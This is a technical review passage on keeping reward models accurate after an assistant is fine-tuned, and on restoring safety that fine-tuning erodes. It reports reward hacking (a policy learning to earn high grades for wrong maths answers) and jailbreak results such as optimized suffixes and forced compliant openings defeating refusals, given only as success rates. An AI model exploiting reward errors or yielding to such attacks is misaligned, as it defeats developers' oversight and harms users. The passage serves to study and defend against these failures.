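*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a reward model adapted to one policy can serve another. The method updates the policy and the reward model in turn. The reward model ranks the policy's responses, and the policy learns from the rankings through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The reward model then learns from new pairs that match a response from the updated policy with one from its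 predecessor. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the method assumes that the newer response is better. It discards pairs in which the existing reward model strongly prefers the older response.

They first applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4's own. Llama's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with an unchanged reward model reached 47.2%.

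Shi and colleagues then used the reward models to train a different company's assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct, in one round of DPO. Mistral's win rate rose from 19.4% to 42.0% with the unadapted reward model and to 46.8% with the one adapted to Llama, so what the reward model had learned from Llama's outputs was also useful for Mistral's. The result is also encouraging for anyone who would rather not adapt the reward model, since the unadapted one achieved 22.6 points of the adapted one's 27.4-point gain.

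Mistral is not a fine-tuned Llama, though. Both are general assistants that answered prompts from the same collection, so their outputs may have more in common than those of a general assistant and a hospital's letter-writer. A single round of DPO also gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The hospital could not simply copy the method of adaptation either. The newer response is likely to be better when the policy has just been trained towards higher scores, but the hospital's fine-tuning had a different aim and may have weakened the behaviour that the hospital wants to restore.

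How much breadth a reward model needs depends on what the fine-tuning changed. If it changed only the wording, an ordinary reward model may suffice. In controlled experiments, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that ordinary reward models ranked paraphrased responses perfectly, while "implicit" ones, which compute a score from a language model's own output probabilities, were extremely inaccurate. A change in what people want is harder to cover. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick, from four responses to the same prompt in different styles, the one that suited a given preference. The best of 24 reward models did so only 49% of the time.

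High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good training either. POLAR's small and large versions ranked preference pairs about equally well, yet Llama-3.1 reached 56.3 with the large version and 52.7 with the small one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy that learned from a purpose-trained judge reached a quality rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy that learned from an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

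### Which policy the KL penalty should use as its reference

A narrow reward model could still be safe to keep if the policy only produced outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the KL penalty, which is meant to ensure this. In one experiment, a small language model graded another's answers to maths problems. The policy's true accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty, but fell to 1.9% without it because the policy learned to get high grades for wrong answers. This is stronger evidence for the penalty than Gao and colleagues found, though the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

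Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turned the same idea into an inequality. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let e be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on its training data. For a new policy, the average error of the scores is at most

C · e, where C = √(average of w² over the training data).

Here w is each output's importance weight. If the new policy's outputs match the training data, C is 1. Suppose clinical letters made up 1% of the training data and make up half of the new policy's output. Each letter then has a weight of 50, and C is about 5. A typical error of 0.1 in training therefore allows an average error of up to 0.5 on the new outputs. If letters made up only 0.1% of the training data, C would be about 16, and the bound would be wider than the whole scale. This is a worst case, so the actual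 error could be far smaller.

Tang and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the reward model's training data. Staying close to the reference then helps keep C low but doesn't guarantee it, because a few very large weights have a great influence once squared. After a hospital fine-tunes the assistant, the assumption holds only if the reference is the original policy.

According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the penalty is meant to preserve the reference policy's knowledge and to limit reward hacking. The hospital would need to use the modified policy as the reference to preserve knowledge, but the original policy to limit reward hacking.

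The formula for the ideal result of training makes the conflict explicit. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy that training started from does not appear in it. If the original policy is the reference, training that runs to completion gives the same result as if the hospital had never fine-tuned the assistant.

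Suppose the assistant writes either terse letters or long ones. Terse letters make up 0.1% of the original policy's output and 40% of the modified policy's, and the reward model scores them 0.2 higher than long ones. With β at 0.05, the exponential multiplies the odds of a terse letter by e⁴, or about 55. The share of terse letters ends at 97% if the modified policy is the reference and 5% if the original policy is. If terse letters really are better, using the original policy as the reference removes most of what the hospital taught the assistant, even though the reward model was right. If the reward model overrates them, using the modified policy does almost nothing to limit the error. The penalty works the same way in both cases because it depends only on probabilities, not on whether a change was an improvement.

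Developers can compromise by splitting the penalty equally between the two references, which would end at 59%, or by stopping training early, which would also preserve part of the fine-tuning. They can also move the reference during training, as Ackermann and colleagues do, but they still have to choose where it starts. With each option, developers are deciding how far to trust the reward model on new outputs, and they would need some evidence of its accuracy on those outputs to decide well.

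Neither reference helps with a change in the prompts. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses, and a KL penalty limits only the factor for responses. If the developer's labellers compared answers to everyday questions and the hospital's prompts are ward notes, the factor for prompts is large whatever the assistant writes.

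## The view that the old reward model can be corrected without new labels

A developer could find out how far to trust the old reward model by paying for labels on the hospital's letters. Other data costs almost nothing. The developer already has the old preference pairs, the modified policy can generate any number of unlabelled letters, and anyone with both policies' weights can compute the probability of a given response under each. Several research groups have tried to correct a reward model using only such data. The attempt with the strongest theoretical basis draws on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data gathered under an old one.

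### Estimating one policy's results from another's data

Suppose 10% of the original policy's letters are short and 90% are long, while 60% of the modified policy's are short and 40% are long. Clinicians have rated 100 of the original policy's letters. The 10 short ones average 0.8 and the 90 long ones 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. Nobody has rated the modified policy's letters, but it writes short ones six times as often, so each rating of a short letter should count six times. Each rating of a long letter should count 40/90, or about 0.44, times. The reweighted average is (10 × 6 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.44 × 0.5) / 100, or about 0.68. This is correct if the two policies' short letters are equally good, and so are their long ones.

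The multipliers 6 and 0.44 are importance weights. In general, for any quantity f,

average of f(y) over the new policy's outputs = average of [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · f(y) over the old policy's outputs.

This holds exactly because the old policy writes y with probability π_old(y), which cancels the denominator. With limited data the estimate is noisy. In the example it depends mostly on ten ratings, and an error in one of them is multiplied by six. The standard precaution when choosing between policies this way, described in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, is to subtract a "pessimistic" adjustment from the estimates. Language-model developers already use importance weights for a related purpose. In *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the guide to a feature of the training library verl, the weights correct the samples from which the policy itself learns.

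### Reweighting preference pairs

Ackermann and colleagues, whose argument that unlimited old data may not be enough supports retraining, apply the same identity to the reward model's loss. A labelled pair comes about in three steps: a prompt arrives, the policy writes two responses, and a person prefers one. Under a policy π, the probability of a particular pair is

P(x) · π(winner|x) · π(loser|x) · P(people prefer the winner to the loser).

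Dividing this probability under the new policy by the same probability under the old one gives the pair's weight. If the prompts and the people are the same in both cases, the first and last factors cancel and leave

w = [π_new(winner|x) / π_old(winner|x)] · [π_new(loser|x) / π_old(loser|x)].

The loss on the new policy's pairs is then an average over the old ones:

L_new(θ) = average over old pairs of w · (−log σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser))).

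With enough old pairs, minimizing this reweighted loss leads to θ_new, the best reward model for the new policy, without new labels.

In the hospital's case neither factor cancels, because both the prompts and the judges are different. The missing ratios can't be computed from the policies' probabilities.

Reweighting also needs old pairs that resemble the new outputs. In the earlier example about answer length, the longer answer won every old comparison. Since a weight changes how much a pair counts but not which response won, the reward model would still learn "longer is better" under any weights.

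### Ten thousand pairs worth 183

Importance weights for text get large quickly, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 100-token response is about 4% more likely under the new policy, the whole response is e⁴, or about 55, times more likely. A pair of such responses has a weight of e⁸, so it influences the loss as much as about 2,981 pairs of weight 1.

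Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average. If all weights are equal, n_eff is simply the number of pairs n. If one weight dwarfs the rest, n_eff is close to 1. Suppose the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The average weight is then e^(m + s²/2) and the average squared weight is e^(2m + 2s²), so

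n_eff ≈ n · e^(−s²).

With s at 2, 10,000 pairs carry the information of about 183. With s at 3, they carry the information of about one.

It takes little training to get there. The weights must average 1 over the old policy's pairs, so m equals −s²/2, and s² is four times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, measured per response. A standard deviation of 2 corresponds to a KL divergence of 1, and at a divergence of 2 the 10,000 pairs are worth about three. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their training runs on an axis that extends to 80. The bell curve is a rough assumption, especially for the extreme weights, which matter most, but raw weights are almost certainly useless at divergences that large.

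### The method of Ackermann and colleagues

The theory does guarantee success eventually. Let W be the largest weight, M the largest possible loss on one pair, and R_n a measure of how well the available reward models could fit pure noise in n pairs (the Rademacher complexity). With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the reweighted reward model exceeds the best achievable loss on the new policy's pairs by no more than

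4W · R_n + W · M · √((2/n) · ln(2/δ)).

Both terms shrink towards zero as n grows, but W multiplies both. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 pairs. If M is 1 and δ is 5%, the second term is 0.005 when all weights are 1, and about 15 when the largest weight is 2,981. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound of 15 guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 at that largest weight would require about 6.6 billion pairs.

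Their practical procedure works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the old pairs in the ordinary way, and train the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses. (Most of the experiments use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.)
2. Compute each old pair's weight from its probabilities under the current policy and the original one, and fit a reward model again to the same pairs with these weights.
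3. Make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. Reset the value function and the optimizer's stored averages, since both belonged to the previous reward model.
4. Train the policy for another 100,000 responses, and return to step 2 if another stage is to follow.

In principle the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. Refitting it more often than every 100,000 responses also gave worse results, perhaps because the value function takes time to adjust to each new reward model. On eight GPUs, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

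Two adjustments control the weights. The first replaces each weight w with w / (0.9 + 0.1w), which never exceeds 10. The second, called flattening, raises the result to the power 0.001. Both reduce noise but add some bias.

As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. On the Reddit summarization task, Pythia 1B, a small model, beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after two stages of the new method and 73.6% after three. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, so the improvement over PPO is unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge instead of the gold model, the new method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three points for each of two models.

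### What the reweighting contributed

It is much less clear that importance weighting caused the improvement. Flattening alone turns a weight of 2,981 into 1.008. The appendix shows that the exponent applies to the already limited ratio, so the final weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023. This is the largest possible weight, so no pair can count more than about a quarter of a percent extra.

Weights can fall further than they can rise. If a pair's two responses contain 200 tokens in total and each token is 2.7 times less likely under the new policy, as might happen after heavy training, the pair's final weight is about 0.82. The adjusted weights may therefore slightly discount old responses that the new policy would never write, but they can't concentrate the reward model's training on the few it would write, which the theory requires.

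The researchers also ran an ablation on Pythia 1B, adding parts of the method separately, with one run per row. The results support the same conclusion.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

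Moving the KL reference, with no change to the reward model, gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The other 4.2 are uncertain, given how much results vary between runs. They may not come from the weights, because the full method also fits a new reward model at each stage. Even without weights, a second reward model fitted to the same pairs would probably make somewhat different mistakes, so the policy would have to stop exploiting the first model's mistakes. A run that refitted the reward model at each stage without weights, and changed nothing else, would show whether the weights help, but the ablation doesn't include one.

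Stronger weighting also doesn't help in any regular way. With exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, two stages gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO in the same comparison. If the weights were responsible for the ten-point gain, a thirtyfold change in the exponent ought to show some trend. The appendix justifies 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for the 106-token responses it mentions, the geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009.

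The best evidence for reweighting itself comes from the two-dimensional toy problem in which the first reward model lost accuracy as the policy moved. Ackermann and colleagues used raw weights, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated. Reweighting can plausibly correct a reward model when the old and new policies overlap enough. The language experiments mainly support moving the KL reference. For the hospital, that would mean using the modified policy as the reference, which does little to limit the reward model's errors on clinical letters.

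### Who could compute the weights

Computing the weights requires running all the old pairs through both policies, which took about ten minutes for a model the size of Pythia 1B. But unless the fine-tuning ran through the developer's API, either the hospital would first have to give the developer its model, or the developer would have to give the hospital its preference data.

The old responses must also come from a policy whose probabilities the developer can still compute, a requirement that Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation. Many real datasets don't meet it. For example, Reddit users wrote some of the summaries in the data of Stiennon and colleagues, and nobody can compute the probability that a particular user would write a particular summary.

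Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO, takes a cruder approach and weights each response by its probability under the new policy alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the old policy wrote every response equally often, which no useful language model does. In their experiments, WPO beat plain DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three.

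### Two hospitals with the same data

No correction of this type can detect differences in what people want from kinds of answers the original policy never wrote. Suppose two hospitals have identical fine-tuned assistants. Clinicians at the first want a discharge letter to list every drug the patient takes, while those at the second want only the changes. The original policy never wrote discharge letters, and both groups agree with the developer's labellers about every answer it did write.

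The old pairs, the unlabelled letters and the policies' weights are the same in both cases. A method that uses nothing else must produce the same reward model for both hospitals, and if that model scores one kind of letter higher than the other, it is wrong for one of the hospitals. Reweighting would work only if the old pairs contained such letters, labelled according to each hospital's wishes. Any other method has to assume something about what people prefer. Four methods from 2024 and 2025 each make a different assumption, and how useful each method is to the hospital depends on whether its assumption holds for the hospital's letters.

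### Taking the policy's most common answer as the better one

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, generate labels from agreement among the policy's own answers. After a normal round of RLHF, they sample ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy. A small language model groups responses by meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the researchers create a pseudo-labelled pair. The winner is the response in that group that the old reward model scores highest, and the loser is a random response from another group. They then retrain the reward model on both the human and pseudo-labelled pairs, and train the policy again from its starting point.

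With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. But the pseudo-labels agreed with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time. The old reward model's own labels agreed 56% of the time, so the grouping added three points. The winners were also longer, averaging 510 characters to the losers' 449, which could strengthen a bias towards length.

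Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the method, so they reimplemented it. Their version did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, including Pythia 1B summarization, where it reached 57.1% with a large spread between runs.

The method would work badly on discharge letters. The filter tends to reject open-ended prompts. For example, a request to describe the life and reign of King Charles II produced ten answers, no two of which fell in the same group. Ten letters about one patient would probably also differ in some detail. Where the letters did agree, the majority might be wrong. If fine-tuning has made the assistant leave out drug changes, most letters will omit them, and the pseudo-labels will favour letters that do.

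Lang and colleagues also tried a version without pseudo-labels, which trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt by what they have in common. It gained less, reaching 49.1% with simulated judges. This is an odd way to train a reward model, which has to tell two such responses apart, although the human pairs in the same training counteract the effect.

### Widening the gaps between scores

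MetaRM starts from a symptom of staleness. In a paper separate from the one on POLAR, Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, observed that as reinforcement learning changed the policy, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. MetaRM tries to spread the scores out again. It measures their spread on unlabelled outputs of the new policy with

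J = average of σ(|r(a) − r(b)|) over pairs of responses a and b to the same prompt.

Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that increases J. The algorithm computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on old pairs at that trial position, then applies it to the original parameters. According to the researchers' analysis, this gives more influence to old pairs from which the reward model can learn something that also separates the new outputs.

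They alternated this training with reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and compared the results with its supervised starting point on 100 prompts per task. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. On summarization, the rate peaked at 78% after four rounds. The best helpfulness round beat ordinary PPO on 65% of prompts and lost on 5%, though choosing the best round in hindsight favors the method.

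But J depends only on the size of each gap, so reversing the order of three letters scored 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 leaves it unchanged. The old pairs are supposed to keep the order right, but they may not do so for new outputs. Dou and colleagues checked accuracy only on held-out old pairs, where MetaRM did about as well as ordinary training. The rising win rates suggest that the order was often right in their experiments, but the reward model could still have become more confident about some wrong rankings. Similar scores can also be correct, since two equally good letters should get them.

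### Making old and new outputs look alike to the reward model

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume that people apply the same standards to old and new outputs, and that the reward model fails because the new ones look unfamiliar. Their method, DIAL, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. One part of the network learns to measure the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of labelled old outputs and unlabelled new ones. This distance is roughly the least work needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. The rest learns to shrink it while still ranking the old pairs correctly. If the clouds match, a boundary between good and bad old outputs may also separate good and bad new ones.

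The improvement depended on how different the new task was:

- From English labels to translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% on average, close to a reward model trained on labels in those languages.
- From formal rewrites of Reddit posts to the originals, it rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.
- From ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset they came from, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.
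- From fragments of student arguments to whole essays, the rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.508 to 0.556. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855.

Translation leaves a reader's preferences largely unchanged, so aligning the embeddings can help almost as much as labels. Judging a whole essay takes more than judging its parts, and on that task DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap. The essay result seems the closer precedent for discharge letters, which differ from a chatbot's answers in both wording and purpose.

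According to a theorem that accompanies the method, the error on new outputs is at most the error on old outputs plus (K/2) · D, where D is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how quickly the score can change from one output to a nearby one. But the proof depends on the assumption that people's rankings carry over between outputs that are close. Suppose two new letters differ from two old ones only in one dose, and that change reverses the clinicians' preference. D is tiny, yet a reward model that ranked the old letters correctly may rank the new ones wrongly with high confidence. There is no way to tell from unlabelled letters whether this has happened.

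Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related problem, which is that the network can use a shortcut to align the embeddings. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out of a list. The labelled lists each contain several fruits and one vegetable, and the unlabelled lists each contain several vegetables and one fruit. The network may align the two sets of embeddings and still learn the rule "anything but fruit", which picks the right item in the labelled lists and a wrong one in the unlabelled lists. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied unlabelled data as a remedy.

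They also tested DIAL on a policy that changed during training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that they trained with PPO on 227 questions from XSTest. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the questions, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. Whether people wanted a refusal or an answer to a question didn't change as the policy did, so the assumption behind DIAL held throughout.

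### Merging in knowledge of the field

Sometimes the old labels contain the right standard and the reward model lacks the knowledge to apply it. Labellers may have consistently preferred accurate answers, but a reward model that knows little medicine can't tell which of two clinical letters is accurate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, supply the knowledge by averaging weights. They take a general reward model and a language model that someone has fine-tuned on a particular field, both built from the same base model. Each weight in the main layers of the merged model is

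0.65 × the reward model's weight + 0.35 × the field model's weight.

The final layer, which produces the score, comes from the reward model unchanged. The merging requires no training and no preference pairs.

Merging a Llama 2 reward model with MAmmoTH, a mathematics model, raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. When the reward model chose among 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Merging with a programming model improved the ranking of code in benchmark pairs, but accuracy in choosing among 16 answers to programming problems stayed at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues did not test medicine or use a merged reward model for reinforcement learning.

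The hospital's own fine-tuned assistant is already a suitable field model. If the developer built the reward model from the same base, the two could be merged without anyone sharing patient notes or old preference data, although one side would still have to share its model. This goes further than the published experiments. The reward model would also take on some of the weights of the assistant it is meant to judge, so it might share some of the assistant's blind spots. Medical knowledge would not be enough for it to choose between a full drug list and a list of changes, since both can be accurate.

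DogeRM also needs a few labels. The share of 0.35 is a choice, and large shares damage the reward model. Lin and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled pairs from the field to choose the share. When they instead trained the reward model directly on one such set of mathematics pairs, its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%. If clinicians can label only a small batch of letters, those labels may be more useful for choosing and checking a correction than for retraining the reward model.

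## The view that the policy should be repaired without a reward model

The hospital may not need a reward model that scores discharge letters. Suppose its clinicians are happy with the letters, but the assistant has begun to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. The original policy handled those requests as the developer intended, and its weights still exist. Anyone who has both policies can try to copy the lost behaviour from the original to the fine-tuned one without using the old reward model.

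### How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on five harmless datasets: programming, school mathematics, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of 550 harmful questions. After parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, the rate averaged 33.6% across the five datasets, including 21% for Hindi and 46% for programming. After full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, the average was 22.2%.

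Fine-tuning makes newer models less safe too. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models with a single pass over Dolly, a dataset of everyday instructions. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama 3.1 and from zero to 24.7% for Qwen 2.5. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports shares of 19% to 31% for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.

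A specialist model can look much safer than that. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a public medical version of Llama 2, about the closest match to the hospital's case in this research. None of 100 plain harmful requests succeeded. But when the researchers appended text optimized to defeat refusals, 31% of their attacks worked. Some of that weakness may predate the medical training, since Bach and colleagues measured a 51% success rate for such attacks on the original Llama 2 chat model, with very wide variation.

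The damage may be reversible. According to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), later training leaves the safety mechanisms in the weights but masks them by over-activating the newer abilities. Training small adapters on a few layers reactivated the safety mechanisms, including in medical models.

### Adding a safety vector to the weights

The method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, RESTA, repairs the weights by addition:

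1. Fine-tune a copy of the original policy on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes most of its safety training.
2. Subtract the copy's weights from the original's. The difference is the safety vector, δ_safe.
3. Add a fraction γ of that vector to the modified policy: θ_repaired = θ_modified + γ · δ_safe. The experiments use γ = 0.5.

Subtracting the unsafe copy from the released assistant mainly isolates safety, because the copy keeps most of the assistant's helpfulness. Subtracting the pre-trained model instead would seem simpler, but that difference also contains everything the assistant learned about being helpful.

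The method assumes that fine-tuning made a useful change to the weights and also subtracted some multiple λ of the safety vector δ_safe. Adding γ · δ_safe then leaves an error of (λ − γ) · δ_safe, which is zero if γ = λ. Nobody knows λ in advance, and fine-tuning may not change a real network in such a simple way.

Three invented weights show the arithmetic, along with a more selective method, IRR, from Wu and colleagues.

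| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Unsafe copy | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Safety vector | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Modified policy | 0.8 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| After RESTA | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| After IRR, before compensation | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 |

RESTA adds half the safety vector across all the weights. This returns weight 1 to its original value, but it also shifts weights 2 and 3, which the hospital's task may need. IRR first finds the changes whose sign opposes the safety vector, which here are the changes to weights 1 and 3. It undoes only those made to the weights that matter most for refusing harmful requests, as measured by the squared gradients of the original policy's refusals. The last row assumes that, of these two weights, only weight 1 matters that much. IRR then adjusts the remaining changes slightly to compensate for what it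 removed.

RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. These are averages over three benchmarks that were not used to build the vector. The 5.1% result also used an extra step that randomly drops 30% of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest. Task performance fell by about 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

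Wu and colleagues found a larger loss in task performance with RESTA. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on programming, only 70% of its answers to harmful questions were harmless. RESTA raised this share to 98.8% but lowered the programming score from 19.0 to 14.9. IRR raised it to 99.0% and kept the score at 19.0.

They also tried Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning changes onto a safety-related part of the weight space. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the method finds this part by comparing a model's base and instruction-tuned weights. After Safe LoRA, almost every answer was harmless, but the programming score fell to 11.9 and a mathematics score from 43.1 to 22.6. Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured 11.6 and 22.7 for Llama 2 with no extra training in either subject, so Safe LoRA seems to have restored safety here by undoing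 nearly all of the fine-tuning.

Chhabra and colleagues edit the weights in a different way. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original policy, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract. The result is a "refusal direction", r. They then change a weight matrix W of the modified policy to

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ W̃,

where α sets the strength and W̃ keeps only the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts. Each output h of the matrix becomes h + βr, where β should be large for a harmful prompt and near zero for an ordinary one. Even a cruder version that used all of W cut the success of optimized attacks on the medical Llama 2 from 31% to 4%. With the medical model's own refusal direction, the rate fell only to 25%, so the original policy supplied something that the fine-tuned one had partly lost.

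A hospital can also repair the model without changing its weights. *HyperSafe* generates an auxiliary network from the fine-tuned model's activations and attaches it to the model. The rate of harmful responses fell below 1% on every model tested, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average.

### Training directly on stored preference pairs

A developer who kept the old preference pairs can train the modified policy on them by DPO. Its loss for each pair is

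loss = −log σ(β · log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β · log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)]).

This is the reward model's loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score r, where π_ref is the reference policy. Training makes the ratio π/π_ref higher for the winner than for the loser.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with five other fine-tuning methods. They first deliberately damaged models with 390 harmful questions, which is more direct damage than fine-tuning on a hospital's notes would cause. They then realigned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 using small samples from two public preference datasets.

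On Llama 3.1, DPO restored the most safety, except when the damage came from LoRA or its memory-saving variant, QLoRA. That exception matters because LoRA is among the most widely used ways to fine-tune a language model. DPO also reduced usefulness more than the other methods, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. Gemma 2's usefulness hardly changed.

The choice of pairs made a large difference. With 500 pairs from the hh-rlhf dataset, one round of realignment by another preference method, ORPO, lowered Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The 950 pairs from safe-rlhf worked much better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their larger number and wider range of topics. The dataset that had caused the damage worked best when its winners and losers were swapped, but a hospital's clinical notes contain no such pairs.

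Realignment also made some models less safe. Gemma 2 initially gave unsafe answers only 2% of the time, and most attempts to damage it failed. When Zhang and colleagues realigned the largely intact versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, unsafe answers increased. All three methods train the model to imitate the preferred answer, which in these datasets is only the less harmful of two. A model that would have refused outright may therefore learn to say more. DPO compares the two answers without imitating either, which may be why it avoided the increase. A hospital should therefore check how much damage its model has before trying to repair it.

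Stored pairs also have the same distribution shift as a stale reward model. Both datasets predate Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so they can't contain those models' answers. DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of old texts and relies on the change carrying over to what the policy writes now. This is doubtful, because the implicit reward models that DPO trains handled even paraphrases badly in the experiments described earlier.

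### Completing the original safety training

Bach and colleagues think that the original safety training was unfinished. It mostly changes the first few words of a response, where a refusal begins. Later in the response, the policy still resembles the pre-trained model. An attacker who forces the response to open with a compliant phrase can therefore often get the rest of the answer.

Their remedy, targeted completion, looks for "base-favored tokens", those that the pre-trained model considers likelier than the safety-trained one does. On 330 harmful examples, it penalizes the 100 most base-favored tokens at each position. At the same time, the policy learns to match a teacher whose logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) are

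1.2 × the safety-trained model's logit − 0.2 × the pre-trained model's logit.

The teacher exaggerates whatever safety training changed. If a token's logit is 5 in the pre-trained model and 3 in the safety-trained one, it is 2.6 in the teacher.

After the Dolly fine-tuning, this repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 1.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 24.7% to 0.5% for Qwen 2.5. The loss on the fine-tuning task barely rose. Llama's mathematics score improved from 72.4 to 78.1, but the repair used training questions from the same mathematics benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence that the repair leaves other abilities intact.

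Attacks that forced a harmful opening still succeeded 44.5% of the time on a repaired model, compared with 47.4% on the undamaged original and 69% to 73% with three other methods. The repair restored roughly the original level of resistance, which was poor.

### The original policy as a teacher

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a repair that needs neither preference pairs nor weight arithmetic. The modified policy answers a prompt, and the original policy scores every token of the answer:

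reward = log π_original(token) − log π_modified(token).

If the modified policy gives a word a probability of 50% and the original gives it 1%, the reward is about −3.9, and training makes the word less likely. Because the modified policy writes the text, the corrections apply to its own mistakes.

The company tested this on Qwen3-8B, which it had fine-tuned on internal documents.

| | Questions about the company | Instruction following |
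|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in fine-tuning on the mixed data, and the model's knowledge of the company also improved. This was the milder case, so the result doesn't show that distillation could recover the 40 points lost in fine-tuning on documents alone.

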